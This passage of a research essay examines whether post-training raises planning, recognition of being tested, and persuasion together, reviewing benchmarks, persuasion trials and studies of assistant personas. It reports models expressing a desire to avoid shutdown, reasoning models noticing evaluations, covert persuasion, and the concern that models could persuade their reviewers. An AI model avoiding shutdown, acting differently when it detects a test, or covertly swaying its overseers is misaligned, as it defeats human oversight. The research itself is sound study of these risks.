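The curve method gives a very rough compute-equivalent gain for this jump. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested two of Meta's models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, which were trained on about the same amount of text, so training the larger one took nearly six times the compute. The larger model solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and the smaller one 34.2%, which implies that tenfold more compute raises the log-odds of success by about 1.54. The log-odds for o1-preview were 4.41 higher than for GPT-4o, so the estimated gain is 10^(4.41/1.54), or about 700. But the gap between the Llama models' scores was wider when the prompt included a worked example, and using that slope lowers the estimate to about 70.

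Neither number is very reliable, because the slope comes from only two models, both from a different company. Still, both numbers are well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 10 for science and mathematics, so reasoning training probably improved planning more than it improved those subjects, at least on small puzzles.

Larger puzzles showed less improvement. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. It recognised impossible problems 27% of the time, which earlier models generally never did, but on one disguised version it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. It cost about 65 times as much to run as GPT-4o. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) found similarly uneven gains on planning questions, where o1 improved significantly on multiple-choice questions but made no notable progress on yes-or-no questions.

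Later models solve much harder planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, GPT-4.1 solved none and GPT-5 solved 152.

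GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 probably don't share a base model, so reasoning training probably doesn't explain the whole jump from 20 to 205 tasks solved. The gains were also uneven across domains. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks in a domain about tightening nuts with spanners, but only 14 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where a standard planning program solved 34.

Recognising disguised puzzles didn't clearly help Gemini 3.1 Pro, which weakens familiarity with old puzzles as an explanation. In its chain of thought, the model often recognised four of the eight disguised domains, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. In each group, it solved seven fewer tasks when they were disguised.

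### The length of tasks that models complete

Puzzles test the choice of steps in a world with known rules. METR's time horizon comes closer to an agent's everyday work, in which plans go wrong and need revision. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people took. In simplified form, the curve is

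ln[p/(1 − p)] = β(log₂ h − log₂ t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives horizons of about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. The odds of success therefore fell by a factor of about 2.6 with each doubling of task length, and a 110-minute task would have had a 28% chance.

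A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attribute the rise mainly to greater reliability, recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, a mix of planning and other skills.

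Reasoning models pushed the time-horizon trend upwards, though less dramatically than they did PlanBench scores. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o3, released 25 months later, had one of about 110 minutes. That is a 27-fold rise. Doubling every seven months would have given a 12-fold rise, so o3 reached its horizon roughly eight months earlier than that trend predicted. The comparison spans different base models. It may also exaggerate the change, because *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that models get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The oldest models pose a further problem, since GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would need substantial changes to METR's scaffold (METR, 2026).

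Growth has since sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks that long. METR has since added longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the new suite, GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year.

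Models did much worse on the tasks in the same update that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a worthwhile goal is arguably part of planning, so even within planning, some parts have improved much more than others.

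Longer thinking helps models make plans and carry them out. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models received the plan and the knowledge they needed, and only had to execute a long series of steps. In models without thinking, early mistakes made later ones more likely. Alibaba's Qwen3, in its thinking mode, stayed fairly accurate even at turn 100.

### Telling tests from real use

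Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) expanded one component of the Situational Awareness Dataset into a larger test. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and the highest score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

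The newest figures come from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, using up to five questions selected for each model. One question asks whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Google's scores rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83, and Anthropic's from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6.

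The 0.83 in 2025 and the 0.89 in 2026 come from different tests and are not directly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the older test and 0.76 on the new one. Prompting also affects the results. A fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08, more than the whole rise among OpenAI's models, so part of the ability to recognise a test is evidently latent.

None of these scores isolates the effect of reasoning training. The Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models all came out after such training had become standard, and Haiku is also much smaller than Opus. Size matters because, as *EvalDetectBench* notes, an earlier study of four families of open models found that internal signs of evaluation awareness grow predictably with model size.

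Reasoning models remark unprompted that they are being tested far more often than ordinary models do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some runs, while models without reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time. But a model that writes no chain of thought has few places to mention it, so the difference might reflect how much models write as well as how much they notice.

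*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing planning and situational awareness on the same models. Its 15 tests include planning problems adapted from PlanBench and several question sets from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The three models with the highest overall scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5 with thinking, are all reasoning models. Yet models with higher overall scores tended to do worse at keeping a stable self-image and at reporting which facts they had used to solve a problem.

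The overall score can't show whether planning and awareness rise together, because it includes both. *AwarenessBench* also counts planning as part of "situational awareness", which it defines more broadly. The 18 models include two well-matched pairs: DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off and on. But the main analysis pools all 18 models, which also differ in size, developer and age.

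### A scaffold that does the planning

Scaffolds allow the cleanest comparison, because the model doesn't change. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold in which copies of a model translate a task into a formal planning language and repair any errors. A conventional planning program then finds the plan, and the model translates it back into English.

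With this scaffold, GPT-5.4's score rose from 33% to 100% on disguised Blocksworld and from 7% to 100% on a disguised delivery task. Its scores on trip and meeting planning, which mostly involve fitting constraints together, fell by 2 and 4 points, within the noise. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing from the scaffold because it already solved about 97% of the PlanBench problems without it.

GPT-5.4's average score without the scaffold, 28% on the four PlanBench tasks, looks suspiciously low because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 may have been running with little or no reasoning, and the scaffold may have made up for that. Either way, the planning program found the plans, so the improvement reflects the whole system more than the model. There is no reason to expect such a program to make a model more persuasive or better at recognising when it is being tested.

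### Comparing the jumps

The table lists the comparisons relevant to the three capabilities. A dash means none of these studies measured the capability both before and after the jump.

| Jump | Same base model? | Planning | Situational awareness | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to InstructGPT | Yes | — | — | — |
| Base models to their chat versions | Yes | — | Rose on the Situational Awareness Dataset | — |
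| GPT-4o to o1-preview | Presumed | 35.5% → 97.8% on Blocksworld; 0% → 52.8% disguised | — | — |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | Probably not | 20 → 205 of 360 tasks | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Probably not | 161 → 245 of 360 tasks | 0.76 → 0.87 at telling tests from real use | — |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4 with a planning scaffold | Yes, same model | 33% → 100% on disguised Blocksworld; no gain on trips | — | — |

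No past jump has been shown to raise all three. Only the Gemini row has two filled cells, and it is the weakest evidence about elicitation. The two models came out nearly a year apart, and Google probably changed the base model, the training data and the reasoning training in between, so general progress alone could explain both rises.

Newer training data could also raise both scores without any new method. PlanBench has been public since 2022 and the Situational Awareness Dataset since 2024, so later models may have trained on their questions. Recent pretraining text also contains far more discussion of how laboratories test language models, which would help a model recognise a test but not solve PlanBench's block-stacking problems. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new tasks so that models could not have trained on them, but what a model has learned about AI testing is hard to remove.

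The rows that compare models with the same base are more consistent with selective gains, but they are too incomplete to rule out joint release. Chat training raised situational awareness but not general knowledge. Reasoning training very probably produced a large jump in planning, but the table has no situational awareness result for that comparison, so situational awareness could have risen just as much or not at all.

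Running the existing tests on DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would fill that cell with little effort, since a program can score both planning and the ability to recognize tests. The persuasion column would be harder to fill because it requires trials with human participants.

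## Whether persuasion rises with the other capabilities

None of the jumps compared so far came with a measurement of persuasion. Several large trials with human participants show that post-training can make a model considerably more persuasive, but few of them isolate reasoning training, so they provide little evidence on whether persuasion rises along with planning and situational awareness. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

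### Scale, post-training and prompts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which included 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points compared with a control group. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

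Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of scale by fitting a straight line to the models' persuasive effects against the logarithm of their pretraining compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that the researchers had given identical chat training, it added 1.83 points. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, it added only an estimated 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85), so scale may have made no difference there.

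Post-training mattered more among frontier models. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two were probably the same size, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAI's post-training. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

The researchers also tried their own method of making models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a conversation would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models, and made the one with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.63 points for developers' own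 models, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from. Hackenburg and colleagues call this method post-training, but it uses extra compute at inference time and doesn't change the persuading model's parameters.

Supervised training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasiveness (+0.26 points). Models prompted to supply plenty of facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points they had when prompted only to be as persuasive as possible.

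A smaller experiment found the reverse for supervised training. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions, written by Llama 3.1 8B at three stages of training. The first stage trained the model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing to write persuasively. The second used examples of arguments, and the third used preference optimization on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. Training on arguments raised the average shift in opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization left it almost unchanged at 0.185.

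The different starting points may explain the disagreement. A model that has just learned to imitate conspiracy websites can improve a lot from examples of good arguments, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues took their preference pairs from the same collection as those examples, so the model could learn little new from them. Their experiment also found GPT-4's texts no more persuasive than neutral ones, which is odd given the other trials and is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

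### What the gains are worth in compute

The straight line lets us convert points of persuasion into compute-equivalent gain with the same formula as for test scores, 10^(Δ/b), where Δ is the number of points a change adds and b is the number that tenfold more compute adds. For the two versions of GPT-4o, Δ/b is 3.50/1.59, or about 2.2, so the newer post-training raised persuasion as much as 10^2.2, or about 160, times more pretraining compute would. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes 3.7 years. The table gives the same conversion for the other methods, using both the slope for all models and the steeper one for models with identical chat training.

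| Change | Points added | Gain at 1.59 points per tenfold | Gain at 1.83 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160 | 82 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 29 | 19 |
| Information prompt | 2.29 | 28 | 18 |
| Reward model, developers' models | 0.63 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Supervised training (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.26 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The figure of 160 is unreliable. A model with 160 times GPT-4o's estimated compute would need 13 times as much as Grok 3, the largest model in the trial, so the estimate extends the line far beyond the data. Even if the line continues, the uncertainty in its slope means the gain could be anywhere from about 44 to 1,900 times. GPT-4o is also a developer-trained model, and using the slope for that group would raise the gain to nearly 90 billion times. If the true slope for those models is zero, no amount of pretraining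 would match the newer version.

An effect on opinion can't keep rising by the same amount forever, because some people won't change their minds whatever they hear. The August version moved people by about 8.6 points, so an extra 3.5 points is a large improvement but not a transformative one. The figure of 160 is so high mostly because persuasion improves little with scale.

### Facts, speed and accuracy

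In Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, most changes that made models more persuasive also made them state more checkable claims. Under the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but 62% of its claims were rated accurate instead of 78%. The newer post-training also lowered GPT-4o's share of accurate claims by 12.5 points. Falsehood doesn't seem to make models more persuasive, though, because telling a Llama model to make up information increased its inaccurate claims but not its effect on opinion.

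A later trial tested the importance of quantity more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues and research them in advance. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary people. The debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

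AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters typed 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

AI also raised more money than canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. The effects on opinion faded, however. Among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

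If AI persuades mainly by producing many relevant claims quickly, it needs broad knowledge and fluent writing. A model gets both largely from pretraining, and reasoning training may not add much to either. Olmo 3's factual recall, for example, was slightly lower after reasoning training than before. Long thinking also takes time, which would reduce AI's speed advantage.

The evidence on whether facts make models more persuasive is mixed. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information prompt in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall increase in persuasion. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Across conversations, citing sources and numbers had almost no correlation with persuasion, while urging people to take a concrete action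 had a strong one. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may suggest signing a petition because the person already seems convinced.

Removing facts altogether is a better test of whether they persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs under several sets of instructions. Its effect dropped sharply when it could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Every other change, including roughly halving the length of its replies, very probably preserved at least half of the effect. Facts therefore matter in at least some settings, even if prompting an AI to use more of them doesn't always help.

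### Open and covert persuasion

People in these trials had agreed to discuss a set topic, unlike ordinary chatbot users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

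The covert chatbot was more likely weakened by people's reluctance to discuss economic policy with a chatbot for long unless asked to than by secrecy. *Just the Facts* found no detectable loss of persuasiveness when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so openness doesn't seem to matter much either way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's persuasive success in experiments has carried over to the real world.

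This makes it harder to say when persuasion arrives. A model could pass a threshold in a ten-minute trial long before it had much influence on the public. The trials are more relevant to the safety concern that a model could persuade its human reviewers, who have to read what it writes as part of their job. But none of these trials tested people who check an agent's work, and they have expertise and reasons for suspicion that survey participants lack.

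### Does reasoning training make models more persuasive?

A direct test would have people talk with versions of the same model from before and after reasoning training. None of these large trials makes that comparison, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Chen and colleagues compared seven models and concluded that recent gains in general capability have made AI substantially more persuasive. But the models' ranking on persuasion doesn't follow their reasoning scores. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over an extra 18.7% of participants, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. Grok 4 came last even though its developer had reported a score on Humanity's Last Exam about twice that of OpenAI's o3. The ranking also depends on the prompt, since GPT-5 did as well as Claude with the better of its two prompts.

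Both experiments included Grok 4, so it can serve as a rough baseline for measuring change over time. In the first experiment's conversations about the minimum wage, GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, was 1.0 point less persuasive than Grok 4. In the second, GPT-5, a reasoning model, was 3.8 points more persuasive. This relative gain of 4.8 points may not come from reasoning training, since Claude also gained 2.8 points on Grok 4 between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both of which can answer with or without extended thinking. Each gain has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The two experiments also differed in which side the chatbots argued and whom they argued with.

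*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with thinking on and off, but the listeners were other language models. The persuading model argued for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that the listener had already answered correctly. Letting it think first lowered its success rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that thinking put conflicting material into the arguments. A model that works out the right answer may well argue less convincingly for a wrong one, but it wouldn't have this problem on topics with no single right answer, such as tax policy.

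Success rates rose by 21 points on average when the listener could also read the persuading model's chain of thought. Most of this gain came from the added length. In one comparison, success rose from 46.3% to 65.8% with the real chain of thought, to 62.3% with meaningless padding of the same length, and to 70.9% when the persuading model repeated its conclusion. People are unlikely to find padding convincing, so tests on model listeners are a poor substitute for trials with people.

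Thinking doesn't reliably help models recognise persuasion, either. In *PerSo*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and asked models which reply had succeeded. Thinking made the smallest Qwen3.5 model they tested this way, with 4 billion parameters, more accurate, but it made the models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters less accurate. This test measures how well models judge other people's arguments, which is a different skill from making their own.

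In the trial against expert debaters, the models replied within a second, which left almost no time for a chain of thought, so they probably won with little or no reasoning at answer time. AI evidently did not need extended thinking to pass expert humans in this setting, though reasoning training could still have improved what the models wrote without thinking first.

Judging by the margins of error in that trial, a direct test would need roughly 3,000 conversations with each version of the model to detect an improvement of 1.59 points, the equivalent of a tenfold gain. The two versions would also need the same prompt and similar reply lengths and delays, or the test might measure the effects of those differences instead.

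### Gains from different methods

The persuasion trials support part of the argument for joint release. Prompting a model or choosing among 12 replies can't add much knowledge to the model, yet each made models clearly more persuasive, so models have latent persuasive ability.

But a large gain in persuasion from one kind of post-training isn't evidence that another kind would produce it. Joint release requires the same method to improve several capabilities. Suppose reasoning training has a gain of 10 for planning and 1 (no improvement) for persuasion, while training on human reactions has the reverse. Post-training can then improve both capabilities tenfold, but neither method releases both. GPT-4o's gain of 160 in persuasion and o1-preview's gain of 70 to 700 on planning puzzles may be an example. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether its newer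 version also planned better or recognised more often that it was being tested.

The reward model makes it more plausible that persuasion improves at a different time from the other capabilities. On the selective view, persuasion should lag partly because human reactions are slow and expensive to collect. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model took about 8,400 hours of participants' time, but the model can now score replies without new participants. A laboratory with a similar reward model could use it on each new base model soon after pretraining. The gains might be modest, as its small effect on developers' own models suggests, and Hackenburg and colleagues used it only to choose replies, not for reinforcement learning. Still, when a laboratory's models become more persuasive could depend more on whether it decides to do this than on when they learn to reason.

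## What training an assistant persona adds at once

Training a base model to speak as one assistant is a good candidate for a single kind of post-training that improves several abilities together, though the persuasion trials don't show whether any kind does. A model that always speaks as the same character can learn to describe that character (a self-model), keep the same preferences across conversations, and learn facts about its situation, such as that it is an AI, who made it and how people use it. If one round of training supplies all three, developers have been releasing these abilities together in every chat model since 2022.

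### From any voice to one

A base model has no default speaker. It can continue a politician's speech, a forum argument or a story about a man whose colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he hopes to get himself. To predict what the man does next, the model has to represent his motives. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to play this way.

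A prompt alone can turn a base model into a rough assistant. One early prompt began with fourteen sample conversations in which an "Assistant" was helpful, and the model continued in the same way. Post-training makes this character the default by making good answers more likely in the Assistant's turns. But the default depends on the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without that format, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file.

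In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers of the first assistants asked base models to predict a helpful AI that did not yet exist, so the character was badly underspecified. According to the summary in *jan s shortform*, the character's traits filled in as text about AI assistants entered the training data of later models.

### Selecting a character or building one

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the base model could already play. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. For example, a model trained to put security holes in code often becomes hostile on unrelated subjects, because someone who would write such code is more likely to be hostile in general. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answers are no longer evidence of malice, and the hostility doesn't appear.

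The rival claim is that post-training builds something new. In the strongest version, the network acquires its own goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. In a milder version, it acquires a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system misleads people even though none of its characters is lying.

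In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models represent the assistant's character internally. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its internal activity for each role. The averages varied most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to reviewers and consultants, and the ordinary assistant was almost at the consultants' end. They define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the assistant's average activity and the average across the roles, and this axis closely matches the direction of greatest variation.

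They then steered two base models along the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants. So the base models had already learned a helpful human character, and the association with being an AI seems to have come later.

Post-training does build some new features. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which just under 1% of a chat model's internal features were missing from its base model. These features often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions, so even a small share could matter a good deal for how the model represents itself. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the selection account explains.

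### Describing its own behaviour

Models can describe habits they learned in training without being told about them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices that never mentioned risk-seeking, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, the simplest possible change to a weight matrix, was enough to produce such self-descriptions. A change that small may push everything the model writes towards risk, including its self-descriptions, without any separate self-model.

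Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 models into broadly harmful behaviour and then realigned them. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the harmful training than before it or after realignment.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes an even simpler case. After fine-tuning on 500 questions, a small model began its answers with particular arbitrary words. It then learned to answer "What will my first word likely be?", which was not in its training. The researchers think it came to associate the answer to a prompt with the answer to a question about that prompt.

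Ordinary behaviour is a harder test, because a model can describe itself fairly well just by knowing what AI assistants are like. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) controlled for this general knowledge in *Strangers to Themselves*. Across nine evaluations, they measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and had the models predict how these rates would vary between situations. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

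| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

Asking models about themselves rather than a generic agent made no difference, except that they understated their own harmful behaviour compared with the generic agent's. Frontier models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

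The fine-tuned models may have done better because their new habits were strong and unusual, whereas Blandfort and Pawar tested finer differences between situations. Training on self-prediction also helps. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it more accurately than other models trained on the same data did. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the gains were narrow and the training changed the behaviour the models were meant to predict. Most of what an assistant reports about itself is therefore probably general knowledge about assistants, which pretraining can supply.

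### Noticing an internal state

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if the description is accurate, it depends on that state, the model did not infer it from its own output, and the model registered the state before reporting it. To test this, Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

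*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on open models at different stages of training. A base version of Google's Gemma 3 claimed to notice something in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. For Olmo 3.1, the researchers also varied the training. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Training | Detections minus false alarms |
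|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −11.5 |
| Instruction tuning, then the official preference training | +9.8 |
| Instruction tuning, then 5,000 preference pairs | +14.4 |
| Instruction tuning, then further tuning on preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
| Preference pairs, with no instruction tuning | +8.4 |

Learning to speak as an assistant was therefore neither enough nor necessary for the detection ability. The model needed practice at telling better answers from worse ones, and the subject didn't matter. The researchers found no trace of the detection circuit in base models, which supports the view that post-training builds something new. But training on 5,000 pairs is a small intervention, so the ability also counts as latent in the sense used here.

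Post-training also hides some of this ability. Removing the internal direction behind refusals from the chat version of Gemma 3 raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Training an assistant to deny having thoughts may suppress accurate reports along with invented ones.

### Steadier preferences

In an early study of what trained assistants want, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that more preference training made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. The assistant character may only have learned to say this, so later researchers tested whether a model's choices were consistent with each other.

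Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better, and the largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled.

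Preferences look less consistent under a stricter test. If a model prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, a single noisy ranking implies that it prefers A to C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would break this rule without creating a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more violations than noise could explain in every combination of model and dataset it tested. A single ranking can still approximate preferences well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), it predicted 94% of held-out choices by seven models, though the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

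Unlike those comparisons, a small test by Marks and colleagues isolates the effect of post-training. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks came next, and had the model continue it from just before the result. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant help with poisoning a city's water, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across 50 versions of the test, while its base model usually gave both results about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had affected even text that was supposed to come from the user.

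Different preferences form at different stages of training. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that instruction tuning set a small Llama model's stances on topics such as abortion, and that preference training on two popular datasets barely changed them. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a different kind of preference that came mainly from preference training. While a model processed passages about one of two meaningless "zones", they added an activity pattern representing a pleasant or unpleasant state. They then switched the pattern off and had the model choose a zone. An Olmo 2 model's choices followed the pattern weakly before preference training and much more strongly afterwards, although the base model already represented pleasant and unpleasant states in nearly the same way.

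That preference didn't depend on a self-model. In the three models Berg and Kaiser tested, the pattern affected choices about as much when the passages described someone called Maya, rather than the model, visiting the zone.

### Training the parts separately

Facts about the assistant are the easiest part to separate, because a model can learn them from ordinary documents. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many versions of the statement "Pangolin responds in German", where Pangolin is the name of an assistant. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had not been shown an example.

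Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, went further by training such knowledge into a base model and adding the resulting parameter change to the finished assistant. Their training documents described an AI with an unusual trait, such as a strong concern for animal welfare, along with made-up companies and products. The new model's parameters are θ_post + Δ, where θ_post is the finished assistant's parameters and Δ is the change that training on the documents made to the base model. The combined model treated the made-up companies and products as real and showed the trait more often, without any new post-training.

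They also measured how decisive the models' preferences were, on a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 100 means always making the same choice. A model that picks its favourite in every pair 80% of the time scores 60. Results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four traits, were:

| Version | Belief in the made-up things | Decisiveness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
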